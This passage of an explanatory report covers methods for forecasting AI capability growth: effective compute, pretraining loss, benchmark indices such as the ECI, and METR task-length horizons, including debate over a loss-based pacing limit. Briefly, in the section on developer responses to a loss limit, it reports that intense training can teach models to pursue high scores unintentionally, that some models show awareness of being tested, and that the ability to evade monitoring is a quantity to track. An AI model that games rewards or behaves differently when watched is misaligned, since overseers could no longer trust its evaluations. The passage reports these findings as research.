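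Displaying ECI lets readers see which capability measure was chosen and avoids some of the dispute about efficiency. It adds no independent evidence about when a milestone will arrive, and any fault in the benchmarks carries over into the forecast.

### Davidson's effective-compute gap

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) is the best-known forecast of takeoff speed that uses effective compute. Davidson's best guess is that AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks would require the equivalent of 10^32 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and that AI that can perform all of them would require 10^36. That gap is four orders of magnitude, but Davidson considered any gap from about one to eight orders of magnitude plausible.

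At Davidson's average rate of 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, before counting AI's own contribution to research, a gap of one order of magnitude takes two years to cross and a gap of eight takes 16. The real difference between narrow and wide gaps is probably greater, because a developer can cross a narrow gap quickly by using a larger share of the world's AI chips for its biggest training run, but that share can rise only so far. Davidson estimated that effective compute would grow by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first and 0.4 once the share stopped rising. At the initial rate, a gap of two orders of magnitude would take two or three years.

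The evidence for the width of the gap is thin. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more jumps of that size might cross the gap, which suggests a width of five orders of magnitude. Brain size suggests a smaller gap. People with 10% larger brains score about 5 IQ points higher on average, so a tenfold larger brain might add 120 points. A tenfold larger model needs about 100 times the training compute, so this estimate is about two orders of magnitude. Davidson called this a heroic extrapolation.

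The brain comparison also treats intelligence as a single scale, whereas AI can be much better at some tasks than at others. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson notes that people may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people farmed, with methods that came nowhere near automating the rest. If AI automates its first 20% of tasks in a similar way, the gap between automating 20% and automating all of them could be very wide. But firms find it hard to hand over part of a job without reorganising the work around it, so AI that can readily take over 20% of tasks may arrive only shortly before AI that can take over all of them.

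The total compute needed for full automation also limits the gap, which cannot be wider than the distance from today's AI to full automation. When Davidson lowered the median requirement from 10^36 to 10^31 FLOP, the probability of a takeoff lasting less than a year rose from about 25% to 40%.

The speed depends on how fast efficiency improves, which is disputed. Davidson assumed that efficiency would double every 2.2 years once investment picked up. This was slower than the rates measured in specific domains, in case those gains did not carry over to training general AI. If efficiency instead triples every year and nothing else changes, the average speed rises from 0.5 to about 0.84 orders of magnitude a year, and the time to cross a gap of four orders of magnitude falls from eight years to a little under five.

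## Pretraining loss

The standard historical estimate of algorithmic efficiency measured capability by error in predicting text. Forecasters can also extrapolate that error, called the pretraining loss, directly. It reflects compute, algorithms and data together, so a forecaster need not separate their contributions. Outsiders could rarely use it for frontier models, because companies kept their loss figures secret. OpenAI published its loss curve on November 22, 2026, and Anthropic followed twelve days later.

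### Cross-entropy and perplexity

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how loss is calculated with the sentence "I really like chocolate". An evaluator gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The evaluator does the same for every token in a text held back from training, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results. This average is the cross-entropy loss, also called log-perplexity.

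Suppose a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the loss is their average, 0.77. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here about 2.15, so the model is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among 2.15 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. Confident mistakes raise the loss sharply. If the model had given the second token 1% instead of 25%, the loss would have been 1.84.

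Two losses are comparable only if they come from the same text, cut into tokens in the same way. Suppose the negative log probabilities of the tokens in a passage add up to 100. If the passage contains 100 tokens, the loss is 1.00. If another tokenizer cuts it into 90 tokens, an equally good prediction of the whole passage gives a loss of 1.11. Evaluators can correct for differences in tokenization by dividing by the number of characters instead.

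### Converting loss into compute

Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), who introduced Chinchilla scaling in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this equation to the fall in loss as training scales up:

loss = E + A / parameters^α + B / tokens^β

E is the irreducible loss. Text is partly random, so even an ideal model could not predict every word, and E is the loss that would remain. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69 for their text, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. When a developer divides compute well between model size and data, the equation reduces to:

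loss = E + k / compute^0.154

The exponent is αβ / (α + β). Solving for compute gives the factor by which it must grow to lower the loss from one value to another:

compute multiple = ((old loss − E) / (new loss − E))^6.5

The factor by which compute must grow to lower the loss by a given amount depends only on how far the loss is above its floor. If the floor were 0.50, lowering the loss from 1.00 to 0.95 would reduce that distance from 0.50 to 0.45 and take about twice the compute. The same 0.05 fall from 0.60 to 0.55 would halve the distance and take about 90 times the compute. A loss curve can therefore flatten even while effective compute grows as fast as before.

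The floor, E, is hard to estimate because researchers have to infer it from models whose loss is still well above it. Besiroglu and colleagues re-analysed the Chinchilla data in 2024 and put E at about 1.82. Their exponents imply that halving the distance to the floor takes about 50 times the compute, rather than the 90 times implied by the original Chinchilla fit.

Developers convert differences in pretraining loss into compute or cost savings to describe their own efficiency. According to Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the company matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open Chinese model, with about a fiftieth of the compute. It then trained a better model for about $4 million and used scaling laws to estimate that an equally capable model would otherwise cost more than $100 million. The measured advantage is a difference in perplexity, and the cost comparison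 depends on the accuracy of the fitted scaling curve.

### OpenAI's curve

Pachocki argued that developers should use loss to compare models and set shared safety standards. Each company would agree not to train past a given loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. 机器之心 lists four reasons for choosing loss. Loss summarises broad ability in one number, and it does not saturate as benchmarks do when models get nearly everything right. It may give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested for, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

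overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the main values. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. In terms of probability, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token about 37%, GPT-4 gave it 40%, and the model at 0.76 gave it 47% (these are geometric averages). Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70, where the figure would be about 50%.

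The effective compute those steps represent depends on the floor. The table uses the Chinchilla exponent and three possible floors. It is only illustrative, because OpenAI's test text differs from the text used to estimate that exponent.

| Assumed floor | Compute multiple from 0.91 to 0.76 | Compute multiple from 0.76 to 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 19 | 8 |
| 0.6 | 74 | 42 |

A forecaster who knew every OpenAI model's exact loss could still be wrong by more than a factor of ten about the effective compute needed to reach Pachocki's range.

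The test text comes from OpenAI's own codebase. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood quotes members of the team behind that model, who said they trusted the codebase as a test because they knew it was not on the public internet. They joked that a model is its "monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single repository for all of a company's code). Using private text makes it less likely that a model has memorised the answers, but it also prevents outsiders from repeating the measurement.

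### The break in early 2026

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, writing for METR, fitted two straight lines to the 13 models that OpenAI had reported. They placed the break in February 2026, when the yearly fall in loss increased from 0.022 to 0.156, a sevenfold acceleration. They left out an unreleased OpenAI model that, according to 机器之心, had reached a loss of 0.732 by November. OpenAI's best public model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was at 0.761.

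The forecast depends largely on which rate is used. If loss kept falling from GPT-6.2 Astra's level at the faster rate, OpenAI's released models would enter the 0.68 to 0.70 range in April 2027 and leave it in May. At the older rate, they would enter it in August 2029 and leave it about eleven months later. At the average rate since GPT-3.5, about 0.057 a year, they would enter it in December 2027 and leave it in April 2028. All three forecasts assume a constant rate, although the scaling law implies that each further reduction in loss is harder than the last.

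Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) reports this concern and doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits the held-out dataset is small. He also mentions that OpenAI may not have corrected for the change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in the tokeniser, the software that cuts text into tokens.

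GPT-4o's new tokeniser could distort the early part of the curve. GPT-4o's loss was 0.904, barely below GPT-4's 0.91. If the new tokeniser produced 3% fewer tokens from the same code, it would have raised GPT-4o's loss by nearly 0.03, more than four times the measured improvement. The measured losses would then understate the progress between the two models, and the older trend would look too flat. But a tokeniser change in 2024 cannot by itself explain why loss began to fall quickly in 2026.

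Testing only on code is a more serious concern for the recent part. A developer that put more code into its training data would probably lower its loss on code more than its loss on other writing. Raschka mentions that developers still adjust the share of code in training data, among other things. Measuring loss on several kinds of text would show whether the improvement was general.

OpenAI's recent history may also explain the break. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved its problems around March 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from that month, code-named Spud, as two years of research bearing fruit at once. OpenAI also still had room to train on more compute, and gw thinks it did so in one or more larger runs over the next five or six months. gw calls this explanation the null hypothesis and criticises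 METR for leaving it out.

If gw is right, neither of METR's two rates is a good guide to the future. The slow one comes partly from years when OpenAI's pretraining had stalled, and the fast one from a one-time catch-up. The average rate would be a better starting point, though still a rough one.

Anthropic's losses offer some support for this account. 机器之心 reports a loss of 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 and 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, a fall of about 0.020 a year. Fable 5.2, the company's best released model, reached 0.237 in September, a fall of about 0.031 a year since April. An unreleased model reached 0.225 in November, which gives a rate of 0.043 a year since Mythos Preview. That rate is probably too high, because it dates Mythos Preview by its release and the unreleased model by internal use. Anthropic's pretraining seems to have improved about one and a half to two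 times as fast as before, compared with seven times for OpenAI. Both companies sped up, but most of the break in OpenAI's trend looks specific to OpenAI.

The sharp break is also missing from measures of finished models. According to 机器之心, METR put the acceleration in loss at roughly four- to tenfold and found no comparable change in the ECI. The two measures are only loosely connected. thezvi points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Their ECI scores in Epoch AI's public data are 126 and 153. The score rose by about 8 points in the seven months from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol, or 13 to 14 points a year. That is close to the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured at the frontier after reasoning models arrived in late 2024.

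Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes an explanation that METR proposed on December 5. Models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, the text they write while working on a problem, and this affects benchmark scores but not loss. If models improved mainly by learning to reason at greater length in 2024 and 2025, and mainly through pretraining in 2026, the index could have risen steadily while loss fell in two very different phases. METR presents this as a hypothesis and has reviewed it less thoroughly than its regular reports.

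### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. In the reply to Pachocki, Kaplan objects to using loss as the basis for a limit, and part of that objection also applies to forecasts. The table shows figures from Kaplan's post, as 机器之心 reports them. AECI is Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
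|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

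The losses are comparable only within each company, so Claude's lower numbers do not mean it predicts text three times as well as OpenAI's models. The AECI scores are not strictly comparable between companies either, because Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one.

The three Sonnet models have nearly the same loss, but their scores span more than 10 points. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. It also scores lower on Epoch AI's public index, at 138 to o3's 147, so the gap does not depend on Anthropic's choice of benchmarks. OpenAI had trained o3 with far more reinforcement learning.

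Over a wide enough range, lower loss goes with higher scores in both companies' models, but the gain in score for a given drop in loss is unstable. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the score rose 4.7 points while loss fell by 0.002. From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, it rose 4.8 points while loss fell by 0.011. A forecaster who applied the first ratio to the second drop in loss would have predicted a gain of about 26 points.

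A limit on loss would also change how developers behave. Kaplan points out that developers can make their loss look worse without weakening the finished model. They normally make smaller adjustments to the model toward the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss, and they could change that schedule. They could add other training objectives alongside next-token prediction, or replace it with a method such as diffusion, which builds up a passage by gradual refinement. They could also let the format of the test text diverge from that of the training text.

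These changes would cost a company almost no revenue, because customers do not pay for low loss. To lower its score on a benchmark index, the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results, and auditors could more easily detect the lie.

Kaplan also expects a limit to push developers toward smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning. They might move some next-token prediction into that later stage, where it would not count toward the limit. If developers responded this way, the loss trend would flatten while capability continued to rise, and forecasters who relied on loss would predict dates that were too late.

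Kaplan thinks this route would also be less safe, because intense training on flawed tasks can teach a model to pursue high scores in ways its developers did not intend. In Anthropic's automated tests of four recent models that went through later training together, misaligned behaviour fell as the base model grew, from a score of 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which may have improved its behaviour.

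Pacing decisions have already begun to affect the trend. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. For limits, Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also track other quantities. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) lists the finished model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

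### What loss would be enough

A forecast from loss also needs a threshold value. The most developed attempt to calculate one is the Direct Approach, which Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu published at Epoch AI in 2023. They reasoned that if a model can write long texts that a judge cannot distinguish from the work of human experts, it can do the intellectual work that those texts require. For example, a model that could write scientific papers indistinguishable from those of good researchers could presumably do much of their research.

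The scaling law connects this test to compute. If E is the true randomness of human writing, the distance between a model's loss and E measures how much evidence each token gives an ideal judge that the model did not write the text. The evidence adds up, so a smaller distance means that the judge has to read more:

tokens needed = s × ln(odds required) / (loss − E)

Here s is the factor by which a human judge needs more text than an ideal one. Suppose s is 50 and the goal is for a human judge to need a whole 5,000-token paper to become 10-to-1 confident. The model's loss must then come within 50 × 2.3 / 5,000 = 0.023 of the floor. The scaling law gives the compute required to reach that loss.

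The result is extremely sensitive to s. If human judges need 500 times as much text instead of 50, the model only has to reach a distance of 0.23. With the Chinchilla exponent, that tenfold difference changes the compute requirement by 6.5 orders of magnitude, or more than nine years of fivefold annual growth. Nobody has a precise estimate of s for experts reading scientific papers. The length of text that should count as a full test is also a matter of judgement, and changing it tenfold has an equally large effect.

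Barnett and Besiroglu presented their figure as close to an upper bound, because building transformative AI may take less compute than imitating human writing almost perfectly. Reinforcement learning has since made models more capable without lowering their loss. The Direct Approach is still useful for showing what a principled threshold would require, but its assumptions fit the AI of 2023 better than that of 2026.

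Pachocki's 0.68 to 0.70 range instead extrapolates from the abilities that accompanied particular losses in the past, and it does not specify what the transformative capabilities would be. A forecaster could use the range to predict when OpenAI's models will reach a certain loss, but would need a separate argument to connect that loss to the Automated Coder or any other milestone.

The record behind the range is also an after-the-fact description. When OpenAI released its chart, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Such predictions are difficult partly because loss is an average over all tokens, most of which have little to do with any particular ability. Suppose that one token in 1,000 depends on a hard step of reasoning, and a new model gives those tokens a probability of 50%, up from 1% in the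 old model. The new model has learned to do something its predecessor almost never managed, but its average loss is only 0.004 lower.

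## Benchmark scores and the indices built from them

A benchmark tests particular abilities directly, unlike pretraining loss. It is a fixed set of tasks, such as mathematics problems or programming assignments, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right. Most benchmarks are informative for only a few years, which is too short for a long extrapolation, so some forecasters use indices that combine many of them.

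### Saturation

Epoch AI points out that evaluators can use a benchmark to tell models apart only while their scores lie between the extremes, and that models pass through this range quickly. Very weak models all score 0% on a hard benchmark, even if some are weaker than others, and good and excellent models both score close to 100%. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

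*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) studied 60 benchmarks and counted one as saturated when the best models had reached a ceiling and their scores were statistically indistinguishable, according to *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026). It found more saturation among older and more heavily cited benchmarks, and less among those with many test items. Keeping the questions private made no visible difference to saturation, though only four of the benchmarks had private questions.

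Extrapolating benchmark scores in a straight line can produce badly wrong forecasts. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 scored 1% in March 2023 on OTIS Mock AIME, a test modelled on a difficult American high-school mathematics contest, and the best score 16 months later was still only 10%. At that pace, models would have reached 91% in 2036, but GPT-5 reached it in August 2025. By contrast, GPT-4 already scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, so that test had almost no room left to record later progress.

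Epoch AI's index, the ECI, allows for this pattern by assuming that scores follow S-curve. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

score = sigmoid(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Difficulty is the capability at which a model should score 50%, and the slope determines how sharply scores rise around that point. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. A model with a capability of 130 scores 12%. Three successive capability gains of 20 points raise the score to 50%, 88% and 98%. The last gain is the same size as each of the others but adds only 10 percentage points to the score, so a forecaster who watched the score alone would think that progress had nearly stopped.

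Slopes differ a lot between benchmarks. WeirdML, which asks models to write machine-learning programs for unusual problems, is about as difficult as ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21 respectively. A model has to gain about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, and about 13 to do so on ARC-AGI. At roughly the recent rate of 14 points a year, that takes two and a half years for WeirdML and 11 months for ARC-AGI.

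A forecaster can undo the S-curve by converting scores back into capability, but the result is imprecise for scores near 0% or 100%. With a slope of 0.1, a rise from 50% to 51% implies a gain of 0.4 points, while a rise from 98% to 99% implies a gain of 7 points, or half a year of progress. A toy model in *a benchmark is a sensor* shows a similar pattern for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. In it, a score of 50% determines an AI system's ECI to within 0.75 points, but a score of 95% determines it only to within 4.

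### Stitching benchmarks into one scale

An index avoids the saturation of individual benchmarks by linking easy ones to hard ones through models scored on both. Suppose two benchmarks each have a slope of 0.1. On the easy one, model A scores 12% and model B scores 88%, which puts B 40 index points above A. On the hard one, B scores 12% and model C scores 50%, which puts C 20 index points above B. C is therefore 60 index points above A, even though A and C were never scored on the same benchmark.

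Nobody knows the slopes and difficulties beforehand, so Ho and colleagues estimated them together with the capabilities, by finding the values that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their method used no release dates or compute figures, so it doesn't assume that capability rises steadily over time.

The scores don't determine where the scale starts or how large a point is. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them while halving every slope. Epoch AI fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model at 170 is therefore as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI says absolute values are meaningless by themselves and advises comparing models instead.

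The published index uses 41 benchmarks and covers only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. In November 2026 Epoch AI changed how it estimates uncertainty. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains that the new version allows direct comparisons between models, such as the probability that one is more capable than another. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

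Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the new version still depends on an arbitrary choice about perfect scores. The index cannot handle a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI enters 99.9% instead. On a single benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a score of 99.9% implies a capability 23 points higher than a score of 99%. A model's results on other benchmarks reduce this effect, but less for the strongest models, which have the most near-perfect scores.

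### The trend and its break in 2024

Epoch AI tracked the highest ECI score from December 2021 to December 2025 and found that two connected straight lines fit the trend better than one. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.5 a year afterwards. The 90% intervals for the two rates, 6 to 11 and 13 to 18, do not overlap. The date of the break is less certain, with an interval from March 2023 to August 2024.

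A forecaster who extended the older rate from April 2024 would have expected a top score of about 149 in November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 that month, a level the older trend would have reached about three years later, in late 2029. The forecast would have been this far off even though the index had looked steady before the break.

Epoch AI's April 2026 study, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, tested for a break more thoroughly. It used four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's task length, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and one built from WeirdML. It fitted eight curves to each measure over time.

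| Curve | Formula | What it implies for future progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | Constant rate |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | A jump, then a constant new rate |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two that meet at a break | Constant rate after any break |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rate rises by a fixed amount each year |
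| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration that depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Rate grows by a fixed percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b / (t₀ − t) | Infinite capability at date t₀ |

A flexible curve can fit old data closely and still predict badly, so the researchers judged each curve by its forecasts. For ECI, they first fitted the curves to models released up to June 2024 and compared the predictions with later scores. They then added the next model, fitted the curves again, and repeated this to the end of the record, a method called expanding-window testing. They judged the curves mainly by the average size of their errors over the following six months. They also prepared the data in four ways, partly because frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is, and reached the same broad conclusions each time.

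On ECI, task length and the mathematics index, the single line predicted worse than curves with acceleration. Splitting reasoning models from other models did best across the three measures. Reasoning models started with a one-time jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. On any one measure, though, several of the accelerating curves did about as well as the split. The study is strong evidence that progress sped up, but it doesn't show whether progress switched once to a faster constant rate or is still accelerating. The difference matters for forecasting takeoff because only continued acceleration would keep shortening the time to each further gain.

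WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single line fitted its scores best. Epoch AI suggests this is because WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, too little to detect a break reliably.

The three results that showed acceleration are not fully independent. The mathematics index includes FrontierMath and OTIS Mock AIME, which also contribute to ECI. All three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

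In September 2026 Epoch AI refitted the reasoning-model trend to the 13 models that had set a new record since September 2024. The trend rose 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for earlier models and other models without reasoning. It predicted a score of 168 for mid-November, with a 90% interval from 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, at the top of that interval.

The frontier had risen 11.5 points in the five months since Claude Fable 5, about twice the trend. Some of that rise may come from revisions to the scale. Lee's earlier *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported a score of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and by November the model's score was 169. Subtracting three points for such revisions would leave the rise at about one and a half times the trend.

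Bogaart and colleagues caution that Fable's score is just one data point, and simulations by Ho and colleagues support this caution. When progress suddenly doubled in the simulated benchmark data, their method usually detected the change within two to three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that contained none. METR separately found that growth in Anthropic's internal index nearly doubled, which makes a real speed-up more likely, but the public index alone does not yet establish one.

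### How the choice of tests affects the trend

Developers know which benchmarks customers and journalists watch, and can train their models on similar tasks. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check each answer automatically, and most benchmarks need automatic checking too. Benchmarks therefore overrepresent the tasks that are easiest to train on. If models improve more slowly at work that is hard to check, such as choosing a research direction, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) will rise faster than the models' usefulness to a research team.

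In October 2026, Epoch AI researchers compared benchmarks with the organisation's own work by giving six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). They concluded that AI could not yet automate the organisation's work, even though the best models by then scored about 16 points or more above GPT-5.

Companies also choose which results to publish, and Epoch AI acknowledges that they may report only flattering ones. It reduces this bias by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards. It can do less about developers training models to do well on the tests, which seems to be more common with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. ECI may therefore understate how far behind those models are.

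The benchmarks vary in quality. In a batch of eight reviews in October 2026, Epoch AI judged one benchmark sound and three flawed, and could not get enough information about the other four. Errors in answer keys matter most near the top of the scale, because they keep even a perfect model from scoring 100%. The weighting of benchmarks is also somewhat arbitrary. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would about double its weight in their method, even though the questions would be the same.

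Few benchmarks are useful across many years, so comparing 2022 with 2026 depends on a chain of short overlaps between benchmarks. An error in one link carries over to every link above it. The chain is weakest at the top because few models have done well on the newest tests. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of those tests for this reason. METR has had similar trouble at the frontier. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

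Gregory Lewis makes a more fundamental objection in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. People write new benchmarks in response to what current models can and cannot do, so the benchmarks change along with the capabilities they measure. The 2024 acceleration in both ECI and task length might therefore be a shared artifact. For example, if benchmarks written since 2024 mostly require long chains of reasoning, the upper part of the scale mainly measures the skill that developers had just begun to train. WeirdML's steady line fits this explanation, but it also fits a real speed-up limited to certain tasks. Researchers could test the explanation by scoring each model only on benchmarks older than the model and checking whether the acceleration remains.

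### What index value would be enough

Nobody knows what ECI score corresponds to an Automated Coder or to the full automation of AI research. Rising 14 points a year from Fable 5.2's 174, the index would reach 190 in a little over a year and 220 in more than three years. There is no evidence in the index for choosing either score as the threshold.

METR's task length is measured in an interpretable unit, hours of human work, and ECI has no comparable unit. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes this as a tradeoff in which an index without a fixed outside meaning can combine many kinds of benchmark, but its values are harder to interpret. A forecaster can convert an ECI score into an expected result on any benchmark in the index, but this doesn't help because no benchmark score is known to mean that AI could do a company's research. It is also uncertain whether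 equal steps on the index represent equal gains in real ability.

A single number can also rank models wrongly for the milestone being forecast. In Lee's analysis, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index but trailed by 164 to 167 on a version restricted to software engineering. Astra's mathematics score was 170. The software score is probably the better variable for forecasting the Automated Coder, although it rests on fewer benchmarks.

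ECI is nevertheless the broadest measure that reflects gains from both stages of training. It also reflects better algorithms, and outsiders can calculate it for competing companies without their confidential information.

The index also helps predict a measure outside its own benchmarks. Ho and colleagues' capability scores accounted for 85% of the variation in METR's task lengths (on a logarithmic scale). Among the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data to compare, the median was 62%. A few of these did better than the index, but each had results for at most 13 models, about half as many as the index had.

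## The length of task an AI agent can finish

Task length is easier to interpret than a score on a benchmark index. METR estimates an AI agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the agent has a 50% chance of finishing. Forecasters have relied heavily on time horizons since 2025, partly because they can at least argue about how many hours of work a milestone would require.

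### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures the length of a task by timing human contractors. They are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents and try to finish as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if three people finish in one, two and four hours, it records the task as two hours long. Where it lacks reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

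The agent then attempts the same tasks. It consists of a language model and software that gives the model tools and lets it work through many steps. METR runs the agent six times on each task, up to a limit on time and tokens, and scores the results automatically. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.

Finally, METR fits a curve to the successes and failures. It uses the logarithm of the human time, so each doubling of task length is an equal step, and the curve has the same S-shape as Epoch AI's curves for benchmark scores:

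chance of success = sigmoid(slope × log2(time horizon / task length))

When the task length equals the time horizon, the logarithm is zero and the chance of success is 50%. METR also calculates the length at which the chance is 80%. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the 50% horizon was about 12 hours and the 80% horizon was 1 hour 10 minutes. Those two points imply a slope of about 0.41, which gives a 40% chance of success on a 24-hour task and 31% on a 48-hour task. Because the chance of success falls slowly as tasks get longer, the 80% horizon is only about a tenth of the 50% horizon.

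An agent with a 12-hour horizon usually works for less than 12 hours, because the horizon measures how long tasks take people, and agents tend to finish them several times faster. The agent's chance of success also varies among 12-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of about that length the agent always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR also counts work as one long task only if people could not easily split it up, so a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks.

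### The trend since 2019

METR published its first results in March 2025. The best models' time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and an exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. The report also said growth might have sped up in 2024 to one doubling every three to five months, but *METR Time Horizons* points out that this estimate rested on only six models.

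In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 and remeasured 14 of its 33 models. The revised tasks left the long-run trend unchanged but made recent growth look faster.

| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Growth per year, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6× |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9× |
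| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17× |

The first row of the revised figures reuses old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. A forecaster who starts the trend in 2024 instead of 2019 estimates nearly five times as much growth per year from the same data.

Part of the recent speed-up came from a change in the test tasks. On the original set, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 8.5 minutes and GPT-5 had one of 138 minutes. On the revised set, the figures were 3.6 and 214 minutes. The two models came out 21 months apart, so changing the tasks alone cut the implied doubling time from 5.2 months to 3.6. METR thinks the new tasks are better overall and probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

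Later models have stayed close to the faster trend. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. The older trend would have given a little under 20 hours. By March, after Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours, she considered her forecast much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). By November, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the doubling time was about 3.6 months. A working week is roughly 40 hours, close to Cotra's 80th percentile.

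### Steady and shrinking doublings

Extrapolating a steady trend only requires counting doublings. Going from a 16-hour horizon to a working year of about 2,000 hours is a 125-fold increase, or almost exactly seven doublings. That would take 28 months if each doubling takes four months, and 49 months if each takes seven.

The doublings may also get shorter. If the first takes four months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the last, the total is a geometric series:

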